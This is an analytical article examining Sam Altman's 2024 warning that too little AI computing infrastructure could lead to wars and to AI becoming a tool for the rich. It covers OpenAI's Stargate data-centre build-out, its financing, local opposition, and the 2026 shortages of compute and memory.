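# Sam Altman's 2024 warning that scarce computing power could lead to wars over AI

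## What Altman wrote in September 2024 and what it claims

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI started in late 2015 as a research laboratory, with no plan to build products. It released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and two years later more than 300 million people used it every week. Altman (2025) wrote that the founders had no idea they would need "such a crazy amount of capital". Much of it pays for data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI.

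In *The Intelligence Age*, a short essay he posted to his personal website on 23 September, Altman (2024) argued that deep learning, the method of training large artificial neural networks on data, works and gets predictably better with scale. He wrote that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may be only "a few thousand days" away, and that prosperity would follow on a scale that is hard to picture. Fortune (2024) highlighted a repaired climate and a space colony among the triumphs that Altman thinks will one day be commonplace.

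Altman also wrote that AI can reach the largest number of people only if computing power becomes cheap and plentiful, which takes a lot of energy and chips. "If we don't build enough infrastructure," he warned, AI will be "a very limited resource that wars get fought over" and will end up as "mostly a tool for rich people". Axios' *Altman's hazy AI utopia* (2024) quoted the line as an admission that the coming age might have distribution problems. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called this passage "the real meat of the meal", rather than the date for superintelligence that got all the attention.

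### Compute, and why companies count it in gigawatts

Compute is the capacity to do the calculations that AI needs, which in practice means specialised chips in data centres. These chips are used for training and inference. Altman explained both to a lay audience at the 2026 Infrastructure Summit, which the asset manager BlackRock held in Washington on 11 March 2026. In Rev's transcript, *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, he compares training to the 22 years a person spends growing up and getting an education. A huge number of chips work through data for weeks or months to produce the model, which is "a file of numbers". Inference is the use of the finished model to answer a question. In the same analogy, it is the one second in which an educated adult solves a physics problem. Each answer is cheap, but hundreds of millions of people ask questions all day, and Altman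 expects some customers to spend millions of dollars on inference for one hard problem.

Companies measure AI infrastructure in gigawatts. A gigawatt is a billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Chip counts quickly become outdated because each generation does more work than the last, while the power a site can draw changes slowly and limits how many chips can run there at once. But gigawatts are a poor measure of how much useful AI a site produces, so no fixed number of them can define "enough infrastructure". At the summit, Altman estimated that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem fell about a thousandfold between o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and GPT-5.4, roughly sixteen months later, though he was unsure of the exact interval.

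### One condition, three results

Altman warned that if the world builds too little infrastructure, AI will stay scarce, it will serve mainly the rich, and wars will break out over it.

Of these three results, scarcity is almost true by definition, since "not enough" capacity means less than people want. The prediction that the rich would get most of the capacity is a fairly ordinary economic one. The prediction of war is about what governments and armies would do, and it needs far more support than the other two.

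Altman does not spell out in the essay how scarcity would lead to war, but the mechanism can be reconstructed. Suppose people want 15 gigawatts' worth of AI at today's price and only 10 gigawatts exist. Sellers can raise the price until enough buyers drop out, or a company or government can hold the price down and decide who comes first. Either way some buyers go without, and some of them may be states. A state that regards AI as vital to its economy or its army can build its own data centres or strike a deal with a country that has them. It can also try to hold rivals back with export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to them. In the extreme case, it can seize or destroy capacity by force. Altman gives no argument in the essay that states would go to war rather than settle for one of the less drastic options.

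The warning is also short on particulars. Altman did not say how much would be enough, or for whom: "we" might be OpenAI, the United States or everybody. He set no deadline either. The essay's "few thousand days" refers to superintelligence, and the only time frame that could cover the warning is the opening phrase about "the next couple of decades". Ralph Losey (2024) read that phrase as running to 2044 and mocked it as a safe bet, because nobody will remember the predictions if they fail. "Wars" could mean anything from an invasion to a trade dispute described in heated language. Taken literally, it most naturally means resource wars, in which at least one side has control of a scarce resource as a main aim. Under that reading, an army that hits a data centre during a conflict over something else has not started a war over AI.

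Still, the sentence has a definite logical shape, and four combinations of events are possible.

| | States fight a war over AI | No such war |
|---|---|---|
| **Too little built** | Fits the sentence | Contradicts the sentence |
| **Enough built** | Does not contradict the sentence, but undercuts its reassurance | Fits the sentence, but lends it little support |

Only a shortage without a war would show that Altman was wrong about war. Even then, because he did not specify how severe the shortage must be or when war would follow, a defender could say that the shortage was not bad enough or that the war has not come yet. His sentence covers only what happens if too little gets built, so a war despite ample building would not contradict it. But readers take "build, or there will be wars" to mean that building keeps the peace, and the warning is a good reason to build only if that is at least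 partly true. If states fought over data centres because the centres had become so valuable, Altman's advice to build would look much worse.

### How Altman restated the warning

Altman returned to the subject several times, and the versions differ. *Three Observations*, a post of 9 February 2025, adds the economics that the essay lacked. The first observation is that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Put loosely, if one step up in intelligence takes ten times the resources, two steps take a hundred times as much and three steps a thousand. The second is that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and that "lower prices lead to much more use". Altman's example is the price per token, the small unit of text by which companies sell AI, which dropped about 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024.

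Taken together, these make "enough" a moving target. If each answer comes to need a tenth of the compute and people ask for twenty times as many answers, total demand doubles, and the next model needs a multiple of what the last one took to train. But the same figures also soften the part about rich people. At a tenfold fall every year, a service that costs $1,000 today costs $1 in three years. What stays scarce is access to the newest and strongest models, so the rich would have a lead of some years more than a monopoly. (Whether a lead of some years in this technology is a small thing is another matter.)

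Altman did not think low prices would guarantee fairness. In the same post, he conceded that rising equality does not seem "technologically determined" and that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up". He suggested a "compute budget" that would let everyone on Earth use a lot of AI, though he also thought that relentlessly lowering the price of AI might be enough.

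In *Abundant Intelligence*, a post of 23 September 2025, Altman wrote that 10 gigawatts of compute might let AI work out how to cure cancer, or might provide a tutor for every student on earth. With too little compute, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize". This is the second branch of the mechanism, in which somebody decides who comes first. The example is weaker than it looks, because in the same post Altman proposed a factory that would produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week. At that pace, the second project would wait ten weeks for the first. The choice is hard only if construction is slow or if the list of worthy projects grows as fast as the capacity.

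Altman gave his fullest account at the BlackRock summit in March 2026. According to Rev's transcript, he said that if OpenAI does not have enough compute, either it cannot sell the service, or the price gets very high and AI "kind of goes to rich people", or society makes "central planning decisions" about its use, which he thinks almost always go badly. His remedy was to "flood the market". This account covers price and allocation but does not mention wars, and neither *Three Observations* nor *Abundant Intelligence* mentions them either. He came closest in March, when asked where the United States is most vulnerable. He named its dependence on global supply chains, and said he could not overstate how scary it was to him that globalisation might fall apart and leave the country unable to keep building AI infrastructure on its own. That worry about states and supply adds a link that the 2024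 essay skipped, but it is well short of a forecast of war.

Meanwhile, Altman increasingly voiced fears about concentrated power and lost freedom, both of which could happen without a shortage of compute. In June 2025 he wrote that superintelligence should be cheap and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". On 23 August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he worried about a handful of companies or people controlling AI without anyone else having a say. *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that he thought fear of AI escaping human control could itself lead to this, by persuading people to trade liberty for safety. Wheatley took that as a dig at Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic. According to 凤凰网's *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese version of a podcast interview, Altman complained in December 2026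 that AI companies had in effect been offering people material abundance in exchange for their freedom and their power to shape the future, which sounded like an invitation to live as a contented pet.

### Whether more supply settles who benefits

Critics had raised that problem in the week the essay appeared. Mark Sullivan, in Fast Company Middle East's *The problem with Sam Altman’s vision for a ‘shared prosperity’ from AI*, read Altman as suggesting that an even distribution requires only enough computing power, chips and energy. Sullivan objected that OpenAI keeps its models closed, so outside developers cannot modify them or run them on their own machines, and he expected the benefits to "trickle down" from rich corporations. The artist Grosser (2024) made a similar point in *The Intelligence Age*, deleting most of the text from a printout of the essay but leaving the phrase about "a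 tool for rich people".

Altman wrote that wide access to AI requires abundant compute, and that without it AI goes to the rich. Both statements mean that abundance is necessary, but neither implies that it is sufficient, which is the claim Sullivan attacked. But the essay offers no other measure for spreading the gains, so Sullivan's criticism still applies to that omission.

The omission may also matter because new capacity goes to whoever bids most for it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), introducing the episode *Dylan Patel*, reported an argument that Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable compute within a few years, because they earn more from each unit and can outbid everyone else. Total supply could then grow enormously while control of it narrowed. This would not necessarily limit AI to the rich, since the two companies might still sell it cheaply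 to billions of people, but access would depend on their decisions. The Decoder's *"Unlimited genius" for all*, a review of *Three Observations*, added that even near-universal access would leave existing inequalities of power in place unless governments acted on them.

### The essay as a sales pitch

Many readers in 2024 focused on the essay's timing. OpenAI was then raising around $6 billion at a valuation of roughly $150 billion, which, Axios observed, gave Altman "plenty of incentive" to describe how valuable AI could become. The round closed about a week later at $6.6 billion and a valuation of $157 billion. In The Atlantic, *It’s Time to Stop Taking Sam Altman at His Word* (2024) compared those sums with reports that OpenAI was burning $7 billion a year, and concluded that the company's main product was stories. The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge called the essay "an investor pitch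 in the shape of a philosophical essay". With the general debate of the United Nations General Assembly about to open, Siegler instead read the passage on infrastructure as a self-serving appeal to governments, whose help with power supply no private investor can replace. A minority were kinder. Chris McKay, in *Conviction and the Path to The Intelligence Age*, attributed the tone to conviction.

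The later versions fit the same pattern. *Abundant Intelligence*, in which Altman called more compute the key to more revenue, accompanied Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI, as The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* pointed out. The March 2026 talk came two weeks after a $110 billion funding round, and Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility* noted that the interviewer sits on OpenAI's board. Some of this is weak evidence that the timing was deliberate, since OpenAI raises money so often that almost anything it publishes will coincide with fundraising. But Altman clearly has an interest in warning of a shortage, because the remedy is to build more of what his company needs to grow.

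Altman's commercial interest doesn't make the warning false, since people with something to sell are sometimes right about why others should buy it. Siegler called the appeal self-serving but still preferred it to the European Union's approach. But if Altman would have written the warning whether or not it was true, his having written it is little evidence for it. The claims about price and access hardly depend on his authority, because they rest on ordinary economics that anyone can check against the market. The essay gives no reasons for the claim about war, so readers have to judge that claim by how states behave.

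## Stargate and OpenAI's attempt to build enough compute

In February 2024, months before Altman wrote the essay, the Wall Street Journal reported that he was talking to investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a venture that might need $5 trillion to $7 trillion to expand the world's chipmaking capacity. He never raised anything close to that. In September 2024, around the time of the essay, OpenAI pitched the White House on data centres of 5 gigawatts each, many times larger than any then running. These plans suggest that Altman meant far more than the industry was building when he wrote of "enough infrastructure", and that he wanted the US government's help to get it.

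### The announcement, and who owns what

Stargate followed on 21 January 2025. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) described a new company that would invest $500 billion over four years in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, starting with $100 billion immediately. SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, was responsible for finance and OpenAI for operations. The other two equity funders were Oracle, which sells databases and rents out computing power, and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm. The announcement gave no figure in gigawatts, but six months later OpenAI restated the pledge as $500 billion for 10 gigawatts, or $50 billion a gigawatt, with a deadline in January 2029.

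In practice, Stargate is more a label for a chain of contracts than a single builder, as its first site, in Abilene, Texas, shows. The energy company Lancium owns the campus. According to Baxtel's *OpenAI*, a directory entry, the developer Crusoe put up eight buildings there and leases them to Oracle, which runs the computing capacity for OpenAI. Crusoe raised about $15 billion in debt and equity for its part, much of it through the investment firm Blue Owl. Oracle owns the chips. OpenAI can therefore use a huge data centre without buying the land, buildings or chips, but everyone else in the chain relies on OpenAI to keep paying.

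Work at the Abilene site also began before Stargate was announced. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a page where the research group Epoch AI tracks the site using satellite images and filings, dates the first land clearing to May 2024, four months before the essay and eight months before the announcement. Not all of Stargate's capacity was therefore new in January 2025.

### What OpenAI's suppliers agreed to

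The largest contract is with Oracle, which agreed in July 2025 to develop up to 4.5 gigawatts more. *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI would pay $30 billion a year. By September, Fortune (2025) put the deal at more than $300 billion over five years, or more than $60 billion a year. Oracle's share of the programme now has one working site, Abilene, and several under construction.

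OpenAI then made deals with chipmakers. In September 2025 Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, agreed to supply it with 10 gigawatts of systems. iAfrica reported that Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment in OpenAI depended on each gigawatt going into service, with the first phase due in late 2026. In October AMD, Nvidia's main rival, agreed to supply 6 gigawatts, and Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI make the chips it designs, agreed to supply 10. Deliveries from AMD and Broadcom were to start in the second half of 2026.

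In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years, an average of $175 billion a year. The company's annualized revenue was then a little over $20 billion. Much of the $1.4 trillion depended on milestones, so it was not all firmly committed. In February 2026 CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of spending on compute by 2030. Because this figure covers a shorter period, the annual average fell less sharply than the total, from $175 billion to roughly $120 billion.

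Adding these gigawatts together would count some capacity twice, because some of the chips that Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom supply go into buildings that Oracle and SoftBank include in their own totals. The capacity of sites with power and working chips is a better measure of what OpenAI can use.

### How much is running

In September 2025 OpenAI (2025) announced five more sites, bringing the plan to nearly 7 gigawatts, and said that this put Stargate "ahead of schedule". That schedule was for securing the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which means signing contracts rather than completing construction. Most of the figures in the table come from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of seven US sites published in April, updated where later information is available. The last row is a campus that OpenAI leased in August.

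| Site | Planned (GW) | Latest known state | Projected completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | Operating; Oracle has delivered six of eight buildings, the other two probably finished | November 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas ("Stargate Frontier") | 2.0 | Under construction (October) | Late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico ("Project Jupiter") | 2.2 | Under construction (June) | End of 2028 |
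| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | Frame and roof going up on first building (March) | Late 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | Foundations (February) | Late 2028 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | Foundations (March) | Late 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 | Some land cleared (February) | Unknown |
| Former uranium plant, Ohio | 10 | Lease signed (August) | 2032 |

These figures are for total power, which includes cooling and lighting. The power that reaches the computers, known as IT power, is a good deal lower. At Abilene it is 824 megawatts out of about 1,150. Companies do not always say which figure they are quoting.

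On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were working by 1 November, based mainly on how long an earlier building took. I think this is likely but not certain, because similar estimates have given dates that were too early.

 In April Epoch AI counted four buildings as running, and it now dates the third and fourth to late May.

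A little over 1 of the promised 10 gigawatts is probably in service, and almost half of the four years has passed. The plan may still be on track, since large sites take years to build and then finish close together. But five of the seven sites are due in the last months of 2028, weeks before the deadline, so even a modest delay would make them miss it. Epoch AI judged in April that there was still time to finish by 2029. It also noted that OpenAI had dropped an expansion at Abilene, after which Microsoft took the adjacent site.

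If the seven sites are finished, they will have as much computing power as 20 million Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick. That is about as much AI compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Abilene has about a twentieth of that amount.

Stargate is only part of OpenAI's compute, which is only part of the world's. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, which republishes Epoch AI's figures from 18 November, lists two large Microsoft sites, in Georgia and Wisconsin, that OpenAI probably uses. It ranks Abilene third in current power, behind an Amazon site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis. If the "we" in Altman's warning means humanity, those sites count towards "enough" compute as much as Abilene does, and a delay to Stargate would not by itself show that the world had built too little.

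### A gigawatt a week

The factory that Altman proposed in September 2025, with an output of one gigawatt of AI infrastructure a week, would dwarf all of this. The bank Citi estimated at about that time that a gigawatt costs $50 billion, chips included. A year's output would then cost:

52 × $50 billion = $2.6 trillion

That is about a twelfth of the annual output of the US economy, and roughly twenty times the average of $125 billion a year that Stargate's backers promised. Citi's figure may be somewhat high. Epoch AI puts the cost of Abilene at $31.2 billion, or about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which would reduce the annual bill to about $2 trillion. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* and *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* give almost exactly the same rate, but evidently all three apply the same cost estimate, so their agreement doesn't support the lower figure.

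Time is as much of an obstacle as money. Abilene took about 126 weeks from land clearing to the estimated completion of its last building. At that speed, finishing a gigawatt every week would require about 126 gigawatts to be under construction at once, more than twelve times the original Stargate pledge. A standardised factory process might be much faster, but even if each gigawatt took only a year, 52 would have to be in progress at once. Altman acknowledged that reaching this pace would take years. The target is best read as an ambition, and missing it would not necessarily mean that too little had been built.

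### Building power stations to avoid the queue

Electricity is the main reason these sites are slow. Cleanview, a company that tracks power projects, reported in its critical June 2026 account, *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, that the wait for a grid connection in Northern Virginia grew from two years to as much as seven. OpenAI's partners decided to avoid the wait by generating power on site, mostly from gas. At Abilene, Crusoe bought turbines derived from jet engines because the makers of standard power-station turbines had backlogs of up to seven years.

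Crusoe finished the first two buildings at Abilene in about twelve months, faster than any other project Cleanview has measured. But problems with power and cooling equipment took the site offline for days at a time during its first winter, and later buildings fell behind schedule. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost at $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including gas plants but not chips. An empty building with power usually costs $9 billion to $11 billion per gigawatt. Amazon's grid-powered Indiana site for Anthropic passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026, when Abilene had about a fifth as much.

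Cleanview sees this as a sign that OpenAI may have made the wrong bet. But the comparison with Indiana is a little unfair, because a developer who joins the queue today can't get Amazon's connection date. An extra $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt is also easier to accept when the chips cost far more than the building and earn nothing until they have power. The stronger objection is that on-site plants have delays of their own. In March, New Mexico's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied gas to Project Jupiter, where the plan calls for 2.45 gigawatts of fuel cells.

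Stargate Frontier recently overcame a similar obstacle. In *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant*, Thomas (2026) reports that the power company VoltaGrid received a permit on 19 November for 620 gas engines with a combined capacity of 2,582 megawatts. Its earlier permit, for 210 engines and 709 megawatts, covered less than half of what the campus needs. Cleanview's *Stargate Frontier* lists only 1.4 gigawatts of IT power for the site, which has no public plans to connect to the grid. Cooling accounts for much of the difference, and without a grid connection the site presumably also needs spare engines. Epoch AI does not expect the first of the ten buildings to operate until August 2027.

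### The Ohio lease and the case against the financing

On 17 August 2026, OpenAI signed a 20-year lease for a campus that matches the whole original Stargate pledge in power capacity. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reports that SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the campus on the site of a former uranium plant in Ohio, with at least 10 gigawatts of new energy infrastructure. The first 800 megawatts should come online in 2028, and construction should run through 2032. Most of the campus will therefore come too late for Stargate's January 2029 deadline.

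Nvidia is backing the first 4.25 gigawatts of the deal with its own credit, and has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant takes it. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would make up the shortfall, up to $105 billion. It is also buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy.

Critics call this kind of arrangement circular. Nvidia puts money or credit behind OpenAI and its landlords, and they fill the buildings with Nvidia's chips, so part of the demand for the chips depends on Nvidia's own support. The guarantee suggests that OpenAI's promise to pay for 20 years was not enough on its own to reassure SB Energy and its lenders, though guarantees by a supplier are not unusual and don't make the demand fake. It also concentrates the risk, because if OpenAI's revenue grew too slowly, Nvidia would lose a big customer and have to pay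 out on the guarantee at the same time.

Some critics think OpenAI and its partners may build more computing capacity than customers will pay for, which is close to the opposite of the shortage Altman warned about. If they are right, compute will be plentiful for a while. But a wave of defaults could then stop construction for years, and a shortage could follow if demand recovered.

OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, answered the general charge of overbuilding in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published on 31 July. She wrote that OpenAI aimed to add capacity "against credible demand" rather than to build the most infrastructure, and that technical and commercial milestones help decide when a project goes ahead. She listed user growth, commitments from businesses and how heavily customers use existing capacity among the evidence OpenAI uses. This is more cautious than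 building a gigawatt a week. But demand can be credible without being proven, and as Friar pointed out, a company has to plan data centres years before it needs them. Less than three weeks after she published the post, OpenAI took on a 20-year lease, though nobody can prove there will be demand in the 2040s.

### Voters against data centres

Public opposition now also affects how much gets built. In a Gallup survey from March 2026, 71% of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area. Their complaints include higher electricity bills, water use, noise and pollution from gas plants, and the few jobs that often remain once a site is finished. Lordstown has banned future data centres, and the Michigan site has met local opposition. In July New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on very large new data centres.

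The elections of 3 November turned this into a national constraint. Mesa (2026), in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win*, reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and that 40 of the results favoured restrictions or went against development. Democrats won both houses of Congress after backing curbs on construction in their campaign. The local results probably overstate national opposition, because they came from places where somebody had already put the question on the ballot, but companies want to build in those same places.

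Texas matters most to Stargate because it has three of the seven sites and almost half of their planned capacity. Governor Greg Abbott, who had signed a 20-year tax break for data centres in 2015, ordered the state's environmental regulator on 21 September to stop issuing data centre permits. He lost the election to Gina Hinojosa, who had called the pause a scam and predicted that he would lift it right after the vote. Ten days after the election, his office told the regulator that the state's grid operator had finished gathering information, and the regulator began issuing permits again. VoltaGrid got its permit for Stargate Frontier within a week.

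Hinojosa takes office on 19 January 2027 and wants a moratorium on new approvals until the legislature passes protections for residents. She has said that she cannot stop data centres that already have permits, which gives developers a reason to get theirs before she takes office. Thomas estimates that Texas could approve another 4 to 8 gigawatts of on-site gas plants by then. The threat of a moratorium may therefore speed up permits in the short run. A moratorium would hurt OpenAI mainly later, at sites it has not yet chosen.

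After the election, Friar said OpenAI would press ahead with its data-center expansion and keep working on its relations with communities "so we can get the compute we need" (Reuters, *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep*, 2026). On 5 November the company published a set of promises, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, which it said it had been preparing before the vote (Moon, *OpenAI says it will protect local resources*, 2026). The document opens with a version of the essay's argument for abundant compute.

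*OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* (Deutscher, 2026) lists OpenAI's promises to pay in full for electricity and grid upgrades, protect other grid users financially if a project falls through, and draw less power when demand peaks. OpenAI will also stop using non-disclosure agreements with local officials and publish construction plans and noise projections before work begins.

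EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges to cover power costs at future US computing campuses* (2026) reports that the pledge applies to future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". SB Energy will own and operate the Ohio campus, and Oracle or SoftBank owns the hardware at the seven earlier sites. The new pledge may therefore cover none of the capacity described here, although OpenAI made a similar promise about its data centres in January. OpenAI has offered residents a separate agreement for the Ohio campus, and in August it was still meeting them to discuss the terms.

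## The 2026 compute shortage and who gets access to AI

AI companies wanted more compute in 2026 than they could buy, and even the richest had to ration it. The Wall Street Journal reported one case at Google (Clark, Woo et al., *The Desperate Hunt for AI Computing Power Is Upending Silicon Valley*, 9 October 2026). Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to bring back the AI researcher Noam Shazeer. Less than two years later, he told one of his teams that Google had cut the team's compute in favour of another project, and he left for OpenAI soon afterwards.

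### Rationing inside companies and between them

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that frontier research at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, has first claim on Google's compute. EconoTimes' *Google Gives Google DeepMind Compute Priority as 2027 Cloud Capacity Tightens* (2026) notes that this can limit what Google sells to outside customers in the near term. OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, to free chips for other work. Tunguz (2026), an investor, quoted Sarah Friar in April as saying that OpenAI was making "very tough trades" over projects it lacked the compute to pursue. One of Nvidia's research leaders told Fortune (2026) that chips were scarce even inside the company. Semafor's *The compute bottleneck could be good for tech innovation* argues that the shortage has a benefit because it forces companies to stay focused.

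The shortage affected customers too. In April, programmers using Anthropic's Claude Code hit their usage caps sooner than they expected, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges 'Bubble' Narrative* (2026). In June, Constantin's *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Google had capped Meta's use of its Gemini models because it could not meet demand. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, told its staff to conserve tokens. Altman feared that a shortage would push society into central planning, but so far executives at a few technology companies are deciding who gets access.

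Some AI companies also rented compute from a rival. In the spring Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that belongs to Elon Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX), and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the price at up to $15 billion a year, more than Anthropic spent on all its compute in 2025. Udinmwen's *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (2026) reports that by November SpaceX made over half its money from these rentals, and Musk had sidelined some of his own AI projects.

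Startups were in a weaker position. The news site The Information reported that Microsoft and other cloud providers were diverting chips to their own teams and their biggest customers, which left smaller firms, including some backed by Silicon Valley's best-known investors, to compete for the rest at higher prices. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, raised its minimum contract from one year to three. That may hurt a young company more than a price rise, since it can't be sure it will last that long. Venture capital firms began to attract startups by offering them access to chips as well as cash.

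### Chip rents rose while token prices fell

Tunguz reported in April that the rent for one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips had risen from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months. In early December CFi.CN's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026) cited an index from the data firm Ornn that showed the rent for a B200, a Blackwell model, rising from $6.38 to $8.92 in three months. The two series may not measure the same thing, but both rose by more than a third. Rents for the older H100 are perhaps better evidence of a shortage, because chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive, yet the price of one-year H100 contracts rose about 38% from its low in October 2025.

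Customers who buy AI by the token saw prices fall instead, as Phillips (2026) pointed out in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026) reports that the average price of a token fell 39% in a month while paid use rose 79%, so total spending still grew by 8%.

Tokens can get cheaper while chips get more expensive because engineers keep finding ways to get more tokens out of each chip. The average token price also falls when customers move routine work from an expensive model to a cheap one, even if no company changes its prices. This probably contributed to November's sharp drop.

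### Why building more may not end the shortage

November's figures show how cheaper AI can use up the capacity it seems to free. Better AI has a similar effect, because a chip is worth more when it runs a better model. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028* that a megawatt of compute usually costs $10 million to $15 million a year. OpenAI used to earn less than that per megawatt when serving GPT-4. Anthropic has since earned as much as $50 million per megawatt, so it has a strong incentive to rent more compute.

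New capacity may also never reach the public. Patel estimates that the leading companies use about 40% of their compute to answer customers and the rest for research and training. He expects the customers' share to shrink, reasoning that a company that thinks it is close to a much more valuable model will use its spare chips to build it. He concedes that few people agree. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) put OpenAI's split in 2025 at roughly half and half, after a year in which research and training used more.

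The podcast's host, Dwarkesh Patel (no relation), objected that the potential profits should lead somebody to build more chip factories. He estimated that $6 billion invested in factories adds a gigawatt's worth of chips every year, and that each gigawatt then earns many times as much. Dylan Patel agreed that the factories would be built, but only after a long delay. Chipmakers depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML, which depends on mirrors from Carl Zeiss in Germany, and each supplier waits to expand until it believes its customer's forecast. Chipmaking tools already take 12 to 24 months to arrive, up from about six. Bank of America expects demand to exceed supply through 2029.

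Computing power became far more plentiful before the 2026 shortage, even as it fell further short of what buyers wanted. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. The shortage therefore doesn't mean that people are getting less AI. It fits Altman's warning if by "limited" he meant that demand would exceed supply, but not if he meant that little AI would be available.

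### The memory shortage

The shortage also reached people who have no interest in AI, through DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. AI servers need a great deal of it, much of it in stacks beside the processor known as high-bandwidth memory. Dwarkesh Patel cited an estimate that a gigawatt of Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems takes about 170,000 wafers of DRAM, roughly three times the number of wafers for the most advanced processors. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips.)

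Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of the world's DRAM, and they earn more by selling it to data centres. Contract prices rose by 93% to 98% in the first quarter of 2026 and by another 58% to 63% in the second, so they roughly tripled in six months. Phone and computer makers have to match what data centres pay or go without. Micron had already decided in December 2025 to close Crucial, its consumer memory brand. Altman made a remark about privately owned memory in October 2026 and later retreated from it.

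Computer memory is the clearest case where more AI for some people has meant less of something else for others. Buyers of cheap phones and laptops lose out. They are rarely rich, and many of them need those devices to use AI at all.

### Cheap AI, the best AI, and any AI

Whether AI is becoming "mostly a tool for rich people" depends on what one measures. The price of a given level of ability has fallen steeply. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, one of its low-priced models, to $0.20 per million input tokens (what the model reads) and $1.20 per million output tokens (what it writes). Take a job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, about enough to read a novel and write a long report on it:

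100,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 + 10,000 × $1.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.02 + $0.012 = $0.032

The job costs 3.2 cents, down from 16 cents before the cut. The model is the same, so only the price changed, and it fell during the shortage.

The best models cost far more. Anthropic set the price of Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in April 2026, at $25 and $125 per million tokens. At those rates the same job costs $3.75, more than a hundred times as much as with Luna. Subscription prices also vary widely. OpenAI launched its top ChatGPT plan at $200 a month in December 2024, while the basic version was free. That is a lot for a household but very little for a law firm, so the gap in access to the best models is mainly between organisations and individuals.

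Being able to pay did not always guarantee access. Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to about forty organisations. Tunguz counts this as an effect of the compute shortage, but Fortune reports that Anthropic held the model back because of its cybersecurity risks, which more data centres would not remove. The trading firm Jane Street is a clearer example of a customer buying priority access. According to Dylan Patel, it has an exclusive contract for the fastest version of GPT-5.6.

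Access to AI has spread quickly. About a billion people use OpenAI's products, which suggests that AI does not belong mostly to the rich. But use is uneven. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* estimated that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer countries of the global North used generative AI in the second half of 2025, against 14.1% in the global South. The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) found that use was growing over four times as fast in the poorest countries as in the richest. The gap can still widen because fast growth from a small base adds few users at first. Compute is also not the only obstacle, since more data centres won't help people who lack electricity, a phone or an internet connection.

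### Where the compute is, and what open models change

Data centres are much more geographically concentrated than users. Dylan Patel estimates that 70% of the power capacity now going into new AI compute is in the United States and less than 10% in China, which leaves perhaps a fifth for everyone else. In 2022 the American share was 45% to 50% and China's was 30% to 35%. Patel attributes the change partly to export controls and partly to American investors' willingness to bet on startups.

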